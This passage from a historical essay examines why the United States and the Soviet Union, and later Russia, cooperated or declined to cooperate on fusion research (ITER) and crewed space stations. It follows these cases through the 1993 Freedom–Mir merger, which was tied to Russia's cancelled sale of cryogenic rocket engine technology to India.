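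Much of the evidence for the dispute comes from people on the winning side, some of them speaking decades later. They had an incentive to make the opposition sound fierce and a little foolish. But the Office of Technology Assessment took the opposition seriously in 1987, while the dispute was still going on. It concluded that the United States could not join a major project with the Soviet Union until U.S. agencies had resolved the security question, which would probably require a decision by the president.

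### Why the Energy Department kept pushing

The Energy Department could not afford the next machine. Its fusion budget had grown more than tenfold in the 1970s, when Americans were worried about energy supplies and pollution. In the 1980s those worries eased and the federal deficit grew. By 1987 the program's inflation-adjusted budget was about half its peak of a decade earlier, and the program lacked the money to finish and operate some of its facilities.

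The department still planned to find out early in the next century whether a fusion reactor was feasible, but to do so it needed either a much larger budget or much closer cooperation with other countries. Congress heard at a 1987 hearing that the program would have to spend considerably more than its $340 million budget to reach its goals alone, and that the money was not available, as Porro reported in *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told*.

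Building a fusion reactor jointly was likely to save each partner money but raise the total cost. Survey respondents who had worked on INTOR estimated that building their reactor internationally would increase its total cost by about 70 percent and add two years. Four partners splitting that cost equally would each pay about 43 percent of what the reactor would cost one country alone, rather than 25 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the estimate applied to other projects, since Europe's experience with JET had probably been better.

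### A design with no promise to build

The next summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986, ended without a deal on nuclear weapons because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defense to the laboratory and Reagan refused. There had been fears that the fusion project would leak the secrets of "Star Wars," the American missile defense program. Still, according to ITER, the two leaders confirmed the fusion initiative at Reykjavik, and a committee took shape with Europe and Japan.

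Representatives of all four partners met in Vienna in March 1987 to discuss the project together for the first time, and named it ITER. They worked from an American proposal for three years of conceptual design, supported by research in each country. Unlike INTOR, the project would have full-time teams and a schedule. The Office of Technology Assessment put the total cost of this work at $150 million to $200 million. The American share would be $15 million to $20 million a year, about three times what the United States was spending on such studies.

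The proposal did not cover building the reactor. The partners would share a design but not develop technology together, so the plan avoided most of the security dispute. They reached a tentative agreement in October 1987 and chose a site near Munich for the design center. After the three years, each partner could build the reactor with some or all of the others, build it alone, or not build it. *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born*, a February 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that waiting had an advantage, because construction might cost $4 billion to $7 billion and governments would know whether Gorbachev's reforms had lasted by the time they had to decide.

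Work on the design began in 1988. The Pentagon's objections did not stop ITER, but they helped keep it at the design stage until the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union no longer existed by the time the partners were ready to consider construction, so no American president had to decide whether to build a fusion reactor with it. COCOM closed in 1994.

These objections bear on the fading claim. Magnetic fusion had lost its military purpose by 1958, so if only the shared object counts, as on the narrow reading, the two sides should have been free to build a tokamak together in 1985. Yet officials objected to equipment and skills that had other military uses, as the broad reading would predict. A technology that is harmless as a whole can therefore still be hard for rivals to share because of a few of its parts. But the objections concerned marginal advantages. Nobody seems to have argued that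 Soviet access to neutral beams would decide a war, and the objections were not strong enough to prevent a joint design.

### The United States leaves

A more detailed engineering design phase began in 1992, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union. Support in Washington still looked strong. A bill before the U.S. Senate (1993) would have directed the Energy Department to refocus its whole magnetic fusion program on designing, building and operating ITER.

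By early 1998, building ITER was expected to cost about $10 billion, and operating it another $500 million a year. The American fusion budget had fallen to $232 million. *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that favored joining, describes how the United States was already reducing its commitment. It had cut its yearly contribution to the design from a promised $85 million to $55 million. Officials had informally suggested paying the same amount during construction, which would have covered only about 5 percent of the cost. They had also made clear that the United States would not offer a site.

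Money was the main problem, but the government had also replaced the program's goal of practical fusion energy with the more limited one of studying the underlying science, which made a reactor-sized machine harder to justify. Some physicists doubted that the plasma would perform as well as the designers predicted, or thought that ITER was attempting too many advances at once. Congress refused to pay for three more years of design work, and the United States left the project in 1999.

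The military objections had largely gone by then. The same article proposed building ITER at Savannah River in South Carolina, where the government had made tritium for its hydrogen bombs. A decade earlier, few in Washington would have suggested inviting Russian engineers to work there. The United States left ITER anyway, which counts against the claim that a technology's loss of military value is enough to make rivals pool it. The end of the Cold War may also have given Washington less reason to pay for a symbol of good relations with Moscow.

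In the 1980s, an advisory panel told the U.S. Energy Department that the department had a "poor reputation abroad for long-term commitment" to joint projects.

### A cheaper reactor brings the Americans back

Europe, Japan and Russia could not afford the original design without the United States, so they asked the engineers to cut the cost by about half. The engineers reduced the planned fusion power from 1,500 megawatts to 500 and the radius of the ring from about 8 meters to about 6. They also gave up the goal of ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the fuel hot without outside heating. The smaller machine could still reach a burning plasma, and the three partners approved the design in 2001.

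President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin ITER. The new design was cheaper, and the country had no comparable machine of its own planned. American fusion scientists had agreed at a 2002 meeting that they next needed to study a burning plasma, and the National Research Council had then recommended rejoining ITER.

China joined the negotiations at about the same time, 17 years after Shevardnadze had put it on his list of partners. South Korea followed later in 2003, and India in December 2005. All three were building advanced tokamaks and expected their demand for energy to grow. ITER offered them a full share of the results for a small part of the cost, and gave their industries practice in making the parts. Each new member also reduced the amount the older members had to pay.

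### Cadarache against Rokkasho

In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted a hard contest over the site, because the host would gain jobs, contracts and prestige. Europe had taken two and a half years to choose a site for JET and had almost lost the project as a result. The agency expected that neither superpower would accept a reactor on the other's territory. It also thought Japan might refuse to take part if the reactor were built elsewhere.

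Canada, France, Spain and Japan offered sites. By the end of 2003 the choice was between Cadarache, an established nuclear research center in southern France, and Rokkasho, on the northern coast of Japan's main island. Cadarache already had a large tokamak and many fusion scientists nearby. Rokkasho was close to a port, which would make very heavy parts easier to deliver. Either site would have worked, so the parties could not choose between them on technical grounds.

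When ministers met near Washington in December 2003, they split evenly over where to build ITER. China and Russia supported Europe, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan, a division that had little to do with the old Cold War line. Many Europeans suspected that the United States was punishing France for opposing the invasion of Iraq earlier that year, though American officials said they preferred Rokkasho on its merits.

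The deadlock lasted 18 months. Europe threatened to go ahead at Cadarache without Japan, but losing a major partner would have raised the cost for everyone else. Europe and Japan ended the deadlock by agreeing on what the losing bidder would receive before deciding which of them it would be. Japan gave up its bid in June 2005. In return, it got a fifth of the staff positions, part of Europe's share of the manufacturing contracts, European support for a Japanese director general, and new research facilities in Japan, with Europe paying half the cost.

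The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006 and committed themselves to building the reactor. The partners of 1988 had avoided making that commitment. By 2006, Russia was a much weaker rival of the United States than the Soviet Union had been, while China was becoming a stronger one. The United States and China agreed to build the reactor together even though their militaries were preparing for a possible war over Taiwan.

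## Why space stations stayed national until 1992

Magnetic fusion lost its military purpose before anyone had built a working reactor. Military plans for space stations got further. The Soviet Union launched three military stations between 1973 and 1976 in response to an American project, and both countries planned for their crews mainly to spy from orbit. Both governments had given up on using crews for this by 1978, but they kept their stations separate for another fifteen years.

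### Crews as spies

The US Air Force began work on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) in December 1963. Officials considered a range of tasks for its crews, according to Scientific American's *Declassified*, but the project's main purpose, kept secret, was reconnaissance. A crew could pick the most interesting targets and avoid wasting film on clouds, but it also needed air, food and a way home, which added weight and cost without improving the pictures.

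MOL competed for money with HEXAGON, an uncrewed spy satellite run by the CIA. According to The Space Review, the contest was so secret that even officials who knew part of the story did not know what their superiors were doing. The Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON first. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, then appealed to the president, arguing that the country needed HEXAGON to keep track of Soviet activities and could manage without MOL. In June 1969 Nixon cancelled MOL instead. The program had cost $1.56 billion over five and a half years, and no crew had flown.

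The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, was responsible for MOL's reconnaissance mission. The NRO's *Declassified Records* attribute MOL's cancellation to budget cuts, the Vietnam War, overlap with NASA's programs and improvements in uncrewed satellites. The war and the budget cuts would have threatened any expensive project, but the improved satellites help explain why MOL in particular was cancelled, since the government kept funding HEXAGON, an uncrewed spy satellite program.

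The Soviet project, Almaz, outlived its American rival. Vladimir Chelomei, who ran a design bureau near Moscow, announced it to his specialists in October 1964, and the Soviet government saw it as a response to MOL, according to RussianSpaceWeb. It made little progress during the race to the Moon. The Almaz stations eventually flew under the name Salyut, which the Soviet Union also used for its civilian stations. The first, Salyut 2, launched on 3 April 1973, according to eoPortal's *Almaz (Almaz Space Station Program)*, but failed before a crew could reach it.

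Salyut 3 carried a gun for self-defense. Zak recounts that ground controllers fired it three times shortly before the station came down, aiming against the direction of flight so that the shells would not stay in orbit for long. The station also fired its thrusters as many as 500,000 times to keep the same side facing the Earth, which suggested to Western observers that it was taking photographs. In July 1976 the first crew of Salyut 5 set out to prove that people could do useful strategic reconnaissance, but their mission "stumbled at almost every step" and ended early.

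Money for the next station began to run short in early 1978. RussianSpaceWeb cites growing doubts in the armed forces about crewed reconnaissance and competition from stations built by another bureau, Energia. The government cancelled the crewed stations on 28 June 1978, partly because of personal politics. Chelomei had lost his protector in 1976, when Defense Minister Andrei Grechko died and Dmitry Ustinov, an old enemy, took over. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Robotic Almaz*, the government planned to continue the reconnaissance by turning three finished hulls into uncrewed radar satellites.

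Spying from orbit was as valuable as ever, but it no longer needed a crew. Fusion had similarly lost its military purpose when fission reactors turned out to be an easier source of plutonium.

### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

American officials considered a joint Moon program before either country had a space station. In early April 1961 they drew up *Draft Proposals for US-USSR Space Cooperation*, which ranged from recording each other's satellite signals to landing people on the Moon together. Close cooperation would have meant letting Russians into Cape Canaveral and showing them details of American boosters, in return for the same access. The draft was dated eight days before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit. Kennedy then decided to compete.

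In a letter to Kennedy in March 1962, Khrushchev wrote that military and space rockets worked on the same principles, so the two countries could build spacecraft together only after they had agreed to disarm. The two governments settled for three small projects that year: sharing weather data from satellites, mapping the Earth's magnetic field and bouncing radio signals off an American balloon satellite. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, assured Kennedy that these would not reveal advanced techniques or American reconnaissance capabilities. During the talks, the Soviet side had asked for a pledge not to use satellites for spying, and the Americans had refused to discuss it.

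By September 1963 the cost of the Apollo program to land Americans on the Moon was attracting criticism. In a memo to Kennedy on 18 September, Bundy wrote that the central question was whether to compete or cooperate with the Soviets, and he favored cooperation if possible. He argued that cooperation would relieve the pressure, and that the administration could easily say its crash effort had made the Soviets willing to cooperate. Two days later Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech at the United Nations. On 12 November he told James Webb, the head of NASA, to work out specific proposals. Kennedy was assassinated ten days later. Congress prohibited NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

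The plan that Webb (1964), in *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*, sent to President Johnson was far more cautious than Kennedy's speech. The United States should enter into no arrangement that might make it dependent on Soviet performance. Webb preferred to build confidence in stages:

1. The Soviet Union would catch up on its obligations under the 1962 agreement.
2. The two sides would exchange data from their past crewed flights, which the Americans could partly check against other sources.
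3. Each would describe its Moon program in outline.
4. They would compare the programs in detail, looking for duplication and for work they could share.

Serious security questions would arise only at the last stage. The United States would lose little in the earlier stages, because it had already published much of what it would give away.

Webb's planners thought the greatest difficulty would be putting one country's spacecraft on the other's rocket. Engineers would have to exchange details of the rocket's design, performance and guidance, and the launching country would need full information about the spacecraft. Thomas Turner, an aviation engineer, had suggested a way around this in *Life* magazine, in which the Soviet Union would launch a large spacecraft and the United States a small lander, and the two would meet in Earth orbit and travel to the Moon together. NASA objected that neither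 country would then develop everything it needed to reach the Moon alone. The planners also considered it against the national interest for an American rocket to put a Soviet spacecraft on the Moon first. A program that met all these conditions would have been two national programs with some coordination rather than a pooled program.

Even this modest plan was never tested. The Soviet government did not respond to Kennedy's speech, and in 1964 it committed to a crash program for its own Moon landing. Khrushchev's son Sergei later offered another explanation for his father's earlier refusals, saying that Khrushchev feared joint work would show the Americans how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had.

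This is a son's recollection, decades after the event, and it is only partly convincing. Engineers inspecting a booster would not have learned how many others existed, but they could have learned how long one took to prepare. The R-7 rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first Soviet intercontinental missile, and it needed many hours of preparation, a serious weakness in a weapon that might have to be launched under attack. Sergei Khrushchev also said that his father was warming to a joint landing by late 1963. If so, fear of exposure explains the 1961 refusal better than it explains the silence after Kennedy's speech.

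### What Apollo–Soyuz opened and what stayed shut

The United States and the Soviet Union began discussing compatible docking systems in October 1970. For a time they planned to dock an Apollo with a Salyut station. In April 1972 George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, went to Moscow in secret to settle the details and learned that the Soviets wanted to use a Soyuz instead. They explained that Salyut had only one docking port and that adding a second would be very expensive. Low's notes show that he believed them. He also saw an advantage for the United States, because docking with a Soyuz would not remind the public that the Soviets had a station in orbit when the Americans had none.

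Low returned in October 1973 to review progress. By then the engineers had exchanged drawings of the parts that would connect, and the Soviets had handed over their report on Soyuz 11, whose three cosmonauts had died in 1971. Low and his colleagues became the first Western visitors to the Soviet mission control center, where he thought their hosts answered every question in detail. American specialists would also be able to work at the launch site.

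The factory that built Soyuz remained closed to the Americans, even though it would be installing American radio equipment. Low advised his hosts to decide in advance what they would do if the installation went wrong and they needed American help. He also asked about Salyut 2, which the American press had reported as a failure. Boris Petrov, who led the Soviet delegation, replied that it was a modernized Salyut that was never meant to carry a crew on that flight and had nothing to do with the joint mission. Salyut 2 was in fact the first Almaz, part of a secret program of military stations that the Soviet Union was running while it prepared for the joint mission.

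This secrecy did not prevent the docking, because each country launched its own spacecraft on its own rocket. The engineers had to agree on the docking mechanism, radio links, cabin air and flight procedures, but they did not need to exchange the booster and guidance details that had worried Webb's planners.

Some Americans still feared technology transfer, but Thomas Stafford, who commanded the Apollo spacecraft, told NASA's historians that he thought the United States had learned more than the Soviet Union. He said Soviet society was so closed that just visiting a launch site was informative, though he had had to "pry it open". He thought the Soviets could have learned management from the Americans. Stafford was defending his own mission, but his point about access is reasonable, since NASA had already published a great deal about its spacecraft.

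NASA wanted the flight to lead to something permanent. In March 1975, four months before the flight, Low proposed joint studies of future space stations and a flight by the Space Shuttle to a Salyut. The two sides signed an agreement in May 1977 to study both ideas. The Shuttle was to visit a Salyut in 1981, and a working group was to consider an "international space platform", though neither country promised to build one.

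Neither project happened. The Carter administration was unhappy with the Soviet human rights record and worried about technology transfer, and by late 1978 it had ended all talks on docking. The invasion of Afghanistan a year later removed any remaining chance. In 1982 Reagan let the basic agreement on space cooperation expire.

Moscow had cancelled Almaz, the last of the crewed military station programs, in June 1978, the same year the talks collapsed. Almaz was secret, so Washington may not have known about the cancellation, in which case the stations' loss of military value could hardly have reassured it. But Washington objected to Soviet conduct and to the loss of American know-how, and news of the cancellation would have addressed neither objection.

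### A station for the Western allies

Reagan called for an American station in January 1984, when Soviet crews had been living aboard Salyut stations for more than a decade. He invited allies to take part, and in letters to their governments that April, NASA (1984) explained that he saw the project as a way to demonstrate "Free World unity, goodwill and technological progress". The United States would pay $8 billion for a complete station of its own, and the partners could add to it.

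In *Ralpha*, John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists described Freedom as a continuation of the space race. He wrote that it was meant to be far larger than the Salyuts, and that contributions from Europe, Japan and Canada would show that the Western alliance was holding together. Pike was writing in December 1993 in support of the merger with Russia, so presenting the original station as a relic of the Cold War suited his argument. NASA's own letters support at least his point about the alliance.

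The letters also dealt with the allies' questions about military use. The Defense Department had reviewed its needs and concluded that it had "no requirements for a manned Space Station". NASA's budget would cover the whole American cost. National security users could still pay to use the station, like anyone else, if their work was peaceful and "non-aggressive".

### What the Pentagon wanted from the partners

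Pentagon witnesses had told Congress that they had no interest in the space station, but by the end of 1986 the Pentagon was less willing to rule out using it. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’*, an unnamed defense official said the station would operate for 30 years or more and asked whether defense or intelligence might find a use for it in that time. A trade magazine reported that the next round of talks with the partners would be postponed.

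Reagan settled the American position on 3 February 1987 in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 257* (1987). The directive instructed negotiators to make sure that the partners accepted American use, for national security purposes, of the American section and of the servicing center that Canada would supply to maintain the outside of the station. The United States would not need the partners' consent for such use and would not necessarily let them review it.

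In April, Defense Secretary Weinberger wrote to Secretary of State Shultz that the United States must be ready to "go forward alone if the price of cooperation is too high", according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). He would not accept a ban on American military activities aboard the station or an equal say for the partners in its operations. Europe was planning to spend $2 billion on the station and Japan $1 billion.

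The United States and its partners signed their agreements in September 1988. The memorandum between NASA and the European Space Agency describes a "civil Space Station for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law". The accompanying treaty let each partner decide whether a proposed use of its own hardware was peaceful, so no government had to accept another's definition. The American definition was broad. In SpaceNews' *National Space Policy*, a statement of US government policy, peaceful purposes "allow for activities in pursuit of national security goals". The United States could therefore permit military research in its laboratory, and Europe and Japan could refuse it in theirs.

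The dispute shows that the military still had some interest in the station. But a lead in crewed stations would not have decided a war in 1988, and the Pentagon was asking only to keep an option open. It had told NASA about three years earlier that it needed no station, and it was not paying for one.

### Fourteen years without a joint station

The dates count against the claim that the loss of a technology's military value is enough to make rivals pool it. The last crewed military program ended in 1978, but the two countries did not return to serious work on joint crewed flights until 1992. The governments had agreed in 1977 to study a joint station and then dropped it, so the gap was not just a long delay while they slowly worked toward one.

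The military value of rockets does not explain the gap either. Apollo–Soyuz had shown that crews could meet in orbit without either country revealing how its rockets worked. Those rockets were also still closely related to missiles in 1992.

Rivalry for prestige better explains much of the period. Kennedy entered the Moon race to win it, and Freedom was partly a reply to the Salyuts. But prestige does not explain everything, because in 1977 both sides were willing to publicly dock an American Shuttle with a Soviet station. Washington treated that cooperation as a favor it could withdraw when Moscow behaved badly.

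Relations improved under Gorbachev, but the two countries kept their station programs separate. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed a new space agreement in April 1987, a month after the ITER partners first met in Vienna. The agreement listed sixteen projects, most of them exchanges of scientific data, and none involved a joint station. Fusion may have been easier to share partly because neither side had a working reactor to show off, while Mir was already in orbit and Freedom was supposed to surpass it.

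The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. On 17 June 1992 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin announced plans for a cosmonaut to fly on the Shuttle and for American astronauts to visit Mir. NASA would also pay Energia to study whether a Soyuz could serve as a lifeboat for Freedom. The 1977 agreement had tentatively scheduled the Shuttle's first docking with a Russian station for 1981, and it was now planned for 1994 or 1995.

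## The 1993 merger of Freedom and Mir-2

In June 1992, Bush and Yeltsin agreed to exchange crews, but each country would keep its own station. The agreement still went further than the United States had been willing to go a year earlier. In July 1991, Bush and Gorbachev had agreed that an astronaut and a cosmonaut would trade places. The Soviet side also wanted the Shuttle to dock with Mir, but the United States refused, reportedly because officials in the Defense, State and Commerce departments feared technology transfer.

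*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), an assessment written under contract to NASA, connects the policy change to the Soviet collapse. American intelligence agencies warned that foreign dictators might hire Russian specialists to build nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them. Some officials wanted to give those specialists civilian work and acquire their technology, and by mid-1992 they had prevailed over others who still distrusted Moscow.

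### What each side lacked

By the end of fiscal year 1993, NASA had received about $10 billion for its space station, Freedom, but had put no part of it in orbit, according to *Space Station* (1994), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. Leon Panetta, President Clinton's budget director, suggested cancelling Freedom. Pike argued that the end of the Cold War had removed the station's main purpose and that few scientists wanted it enough to defend it.

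Freedom also depended entirely on the Shuttle. NASA put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 78 for each flight and planned 80 flights in the 1990s, which implies about a 64 percent chance of losing at least one Shuttle in the decade. Pike thought such a loss might end the station and perhaps American human spaceflight. Russian rockets would provide another way to reach the station.

Russia had rockets, a working station and more experience of long flights than any other country, but very little money. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995) reported that Russia's space workforce had shrunk by 30 to 35 percent in three years. Energia, which had once hired 2,000 young people a year, was hiring 200. Suppliers held back parts, hoping to charge more as inflation rose. Such shortages kept one crew on Mir two months longer than planned.

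The Russian side first proposed the merger. On 16 March 1993, Yuri Koptev, head of the new Russian Space Agency, and Yuri Semenov, head of Energia, wrote to NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin. They proposed combining the two programs in a "joint advanced orbital station" and suggested this could save billions of dollars.

### The station survives by one vote

The White House wanted something dramatic to offer Yeltsin, who was fighting his parliament for political survival. Clinton brought a $1.6 billion aid package to their meeting in Vancouver on 3 and 4 April. The two presidents also set up a commission on energy and space, led by Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin.

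At first the merger made no progress. Clinton's science adviser told NASA to fully consider Russian technology in its redesign of the station, then said a few days later that the White House had not decided to build the design around it. Russian engineers came to Washington to advise the redesign team and went home frustrated in early May. On 17 June Clinton chose a smaller version of Freedom, called Alpha, in which Russia would be a supplier rather than a partner.

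At almost the same time, the House of Representatives approved the station's budget by 216 votes to 215. A panel led by Charles Vest, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had recommended an orbit tilted 51.6 degrees to the equator, compared with 28.8 degrees in NASA's plan. Russia could easily reach the recommended orbit from its own launch site. By then, the main obstacle to a merger was a contract between Russia and India.

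### Rocket engines for India

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet space trading company, agreed to sell the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) two cryogenic rocket stages and the technology to make more. Cryogenic engines burn extremely cold liquid fuel, usually hydrogen, and India wanted them to lift heavy satellites into high orbits. Russia inherited the contract.

The United States considered the sale a breach of the MTCR guidelines. In May 1992 it banned for two years licensed exports to Glavkosmos and ISRO and imports from them, according to the State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). Russia did not belong to the MTCR, but Washington believed Russia had promised to honor the regime's spirit. Russian officials replied that the engine was specialized space equipment, hard to turn into a weapon, and the Indian government denied any military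 purpose.

Russia and India had a good case that this engine was poorly suited to missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253 °C, so a crew has to load it shortly before launch. But the MTCR rules apply whatever the buyer intends, and engineers who learn to manufacture one engine can apply those skills to others. Washington also wanted Russian companies to accept the rules in general, because those companies had much more dangerous things to sell.

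At Vancouver, Yeltsin reportedly suggested that Russia might cancel the contract if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans replied that a role in the station and access to the commercial launch market were incentive enough. They could limit that access because most communications satellites contained American technology and needed an export license to reach a Russian launch site.

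Chernomyrdin postponed a June visit to Washington after the Clinton administration made clear that nothing could move forward until the engine dispute was settled. A delegation to Moscow failed to settle it. The United States then threatened sanctions on more Russian organizations. It set a deadline of 15 July so that Clinton and Yeltsin could first talk at an economic summit. Russia gave way on the day of the deadline, agreeing to follow the MTCR rules and to deliver finished engines to India, but not the technology for making them.

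India learned of this the next day. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao telling parliament that Moscow had invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a party from a contract because of events beyond its control.

Many Russian politicians were furious. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that Ruslan Khasbulatov, the chairman of parliament, called scrapping the deal a "national disgrace". Glavkosmos argued that Koptev had no authority to change the contract and that the company had already handed over about 80 percent of the technology. An American diplomatic source said that India could not complete the engines without the rest.

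Koptev defended the decision to parliament on commercial grounds. He said good relations with the United States would bring Russia about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). He added that keeping the technology from India would eliminate a potential competitor in the launch business.

Russia and India then renegotiated the contract. FlightGlobal reported that Russia would supply seven engines for flight and two mock-ups for ground tests. India thus received more engines than the original contract had promised, but not the know-how. It started developing its own cryogenic engine in 1994 and first flew it successfully in 2014. The American pressure therefore delayed India's program but didn't stop it.

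### Keeping the sums apart

The Indian government's written answer in the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Rocket Engines from Russia* (1993) valued the Indian contract at 2.35 billion rupees, or about $130 million at the exchange rate of early 1991. The press usually put it at $350 million, and it is unclear why the two figures differ so much. The government later told Parliament that India had agreed to pay 4 billion rupees in all for the seven engines and stages in the revised deal.

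*US and Russia link up in space* (Cockburn, 1993) put the canceled Indian order at $400 million, the same amount the United States had pledged to pay Russia. India was buying engines and manufacturing know-how, while NASA was buying time on Mir and work on the new station. The agreement described the American money as compensation for services, not for the lost sale, but Koptev's arithmetic shows that Russian officials weighed the payment against the sale.

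### From September to December 1993

With the missile dispute settled, the merger took shape in about six weeks. On 2 September Gore and Chernomyrdin signed agreements in Washington. In one, Russia formally accepted the MTCR's criteria for missile exports. Another opened the commercial launch market to Russian rockets but limited them to eight launches through 2000. A third set out a joint human spaceflight program, with the $400 million spread over four years.

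Mark Albrecht, who had run space policy under Bush, called the plan "a radical departure" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, but said the alternative might have been to cancel the station.

NASA and the Russian Space Agency completed the detailed plan on 1 November. By then the United States had worked out most of the arrangement with Russia alone, which angered its existing partners, Europe, Japan and Canada. The United States had formally told them only on 16 October that it wanted to invite Russia. They agreed to the invitation on 6 December, and Chernomyrdin announced Russia's acceptance in Moscow on 16 December.

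At the Moscow meeting the two agencies also signed the agreement for the first phase. It provided for up to ten Shuttle flights to Mir and payments of $100 million a year, according to AIP's *Agreement on U.S.-Russian Space Cooperation Signed* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Pike gives the schedule as it stood that month:

1. **Phase One, 1995–1997.** The Shuttle would visit Mir, and American astronauts would spend a total of 24 months aboard. The United States had not had a station of its own since Skylab in the 1970s.
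2. **Phase Two, from May 1997.** The partners would start the new station with a module that Russia built and the United States paid for. They would add a Russian service module and an American laboratory, and a Soyuz lifeboat in January 1998 would make it possible to keep a crew aboard.
3. **Phase Three, through October 2001.** Japan and Europe would add their laboratories, and the permanent crew would grow to six.

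Russia was no longer just selling parts for an American station. The partners could not complete the new one on schedule unless Russia delivered.

### What happened to the $2 billion saving

NASA told Congress that bringing in Russia would cut the cost of completing the station from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion. Finishing 15 months earlier accounted for $1.6 billion of the reduction, because the cost of operating the station in those months would no longer count toward assembly. To finish earlier, NASA would have to spend faster under a fixed annual limit, and it expected to free up the money by using Russian hardware in place of hardware it would otherwise have bought.

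By July 1994 Russia was offering less hardware than NASA had expected. For example, it would provide Soyuz lifeboats only until the station was complete, after which NASA would need its own. GAO calculated that Russian participation would save the station program $0.5 billion but add $0.9 billion in costs, a net increase of $0.4 billion.

Costs elsewhere in NASA's budget would rise by at least $1.4 billion, including about $746 million for two extra Shuttle flights and $400 million for the contract with the Russian Space Agency. The new orbit also reduced what the Shuttle could carry by about 13,000 pounds (nearly six tonnes), and recovering that capacity would cost at least $185 million. The two increases come to about $1.8 billion, almost as much as the promised saving. NASA still hoped to reach its $17.4 billion target, but mainly through cuts unrelated to Russia.

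NASA disputed part of this calculation. GAO counted each extra Shuttle flight at the average cost of $373 million, while NASA counted only the additional cost of one more flight, about $40 million. NASA's figure reduces the total increase to about $1.1 billion, but even then Russian participation saved no money.

The United States did get a more capable station for its money. The crew would grow from four to six, raising the number of people free to do research from two to four. Electrical power would rise from 69 to 110 kilowatts, though NASA expected Russia to receive most of the extra power available for experiments.

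The merger also seems to have helped the station in Congress. Some members who had supported Freedom did not want to rely on Russia's collapsing economy or send work to a former enemy. Clinton won over congressional leaders at a White House meeting on 29 November, where he presented the project as a way to turn Cold War missiles to peaceful use. In 1994 the House approved the station by a margin of more than 100 votes. Russian participation was probably not the only reason, since the redesign had also made the station cheaper, but the vote shows that most members did not see the partnership as a reason to cancel the station.

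### Five motives outside the space program

Logsdon and Millar list five reasons for the merger that had nothing to do with building a better station:

1. to give Russian scientists and engineers civilian work, so that they would not take jobs that harmed American interests;
2. to give the Russian government and Russian companies a reason to obey the MTCR and other nonproliferation rules;
3. to build ties between the American and Russian aerospace elites around Western values;
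4. to send hard currency into the Russian economy and show support for Yeltsin and his reforms;
5. to help Russia keep its human spaceflight program, one of the emblems of its status as a great power.

Russia received the money. NASA planned to buy nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services in fiscal years 1994 to 1997, including the $400 million contract. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this was by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian organizations in the period. The White House had linked the contract to Russia's promise on missile exports when it announced the deal.

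Some American critics asked why their government was supporting an industry that had armed the Soviet Union. The two companies with the most to gain from the station, Energia and Khrunichev, also made military spacecraft and missile parts. The Office of Technology Assessment thought most or all of the money would go to the parts of the industry that supported spaceflight rather than missile production. But it would have been hard to stop engineers who worked on both from using what they learned on the station to build missiles.

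In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar brought together specialists on Russia and security policy to judge the results. Most agreed that the effects were large within the space industry and weaker further from it. Russia had moved much of the industry from military to civilian control, and its companies had gained Western customers. Few thought the station had done much for Russian democracy or U.S.-Russian relations, which had deteriorated over NATO's expansion and its bombing of Yugoslavia.

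They disagreed about prestige. One believed that treating Russia as an equal gave its leaders a constructive way to satisfy their desire for status. Another thought it was humiliating for Russia to be called a great power while American actions kept showing its weakness.

### Did the merger reduce missile leakage?

Most of the specialists thought it did. One observed that hardly any major Russian contractors on the station had been publicly implicated in serious export violations, while companies that gained nothing from the cooperation had often turned to riskier customers. The Russian Space Agency set up an export-control department, trained staff at many of its 104 facilities and turned down a proposed contract with Taiwan.

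This evidence is suggestive but limited. NASA and its partners did not choose the contractors at random. Energia and Khrunichev had products that Western companies wanted, so they might have avoided illegal sales even without the station. One participant pointed out that commercial contracts brought in more hard currency than the station did. Nobody had tried to measure the station's effect directly, and public records would not show transfers that governments failed to detect.

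Some of the people judging the policy had helped make it. Leon Fuerth, Gore's national security adviser and an architect of the merger, addressed the workshop, and one participant had worked on the initiative at the National Security Council in 1993. The editors did not say who made which comment.

The skeptics objected that cooperation could reach only a small part of Russia's rocket industry, and that the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and widely available. One participant suspected that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of a brain drain to attract Western money. Another said China's new Shenzhou spacecraft was clearly an upgrade of the Soyuz and worried that Russia might be transferring other technology to China unnoticed.

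The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* lists reports that from the mid-1990s Russia also helped India develop the Sagarika, a submarine-launched ballistic missile. If the reports are accurate, Russia helped India with a weapon soon after withholding the technology for a civilian rocket engine.

### The Iran Nonproliferation Act

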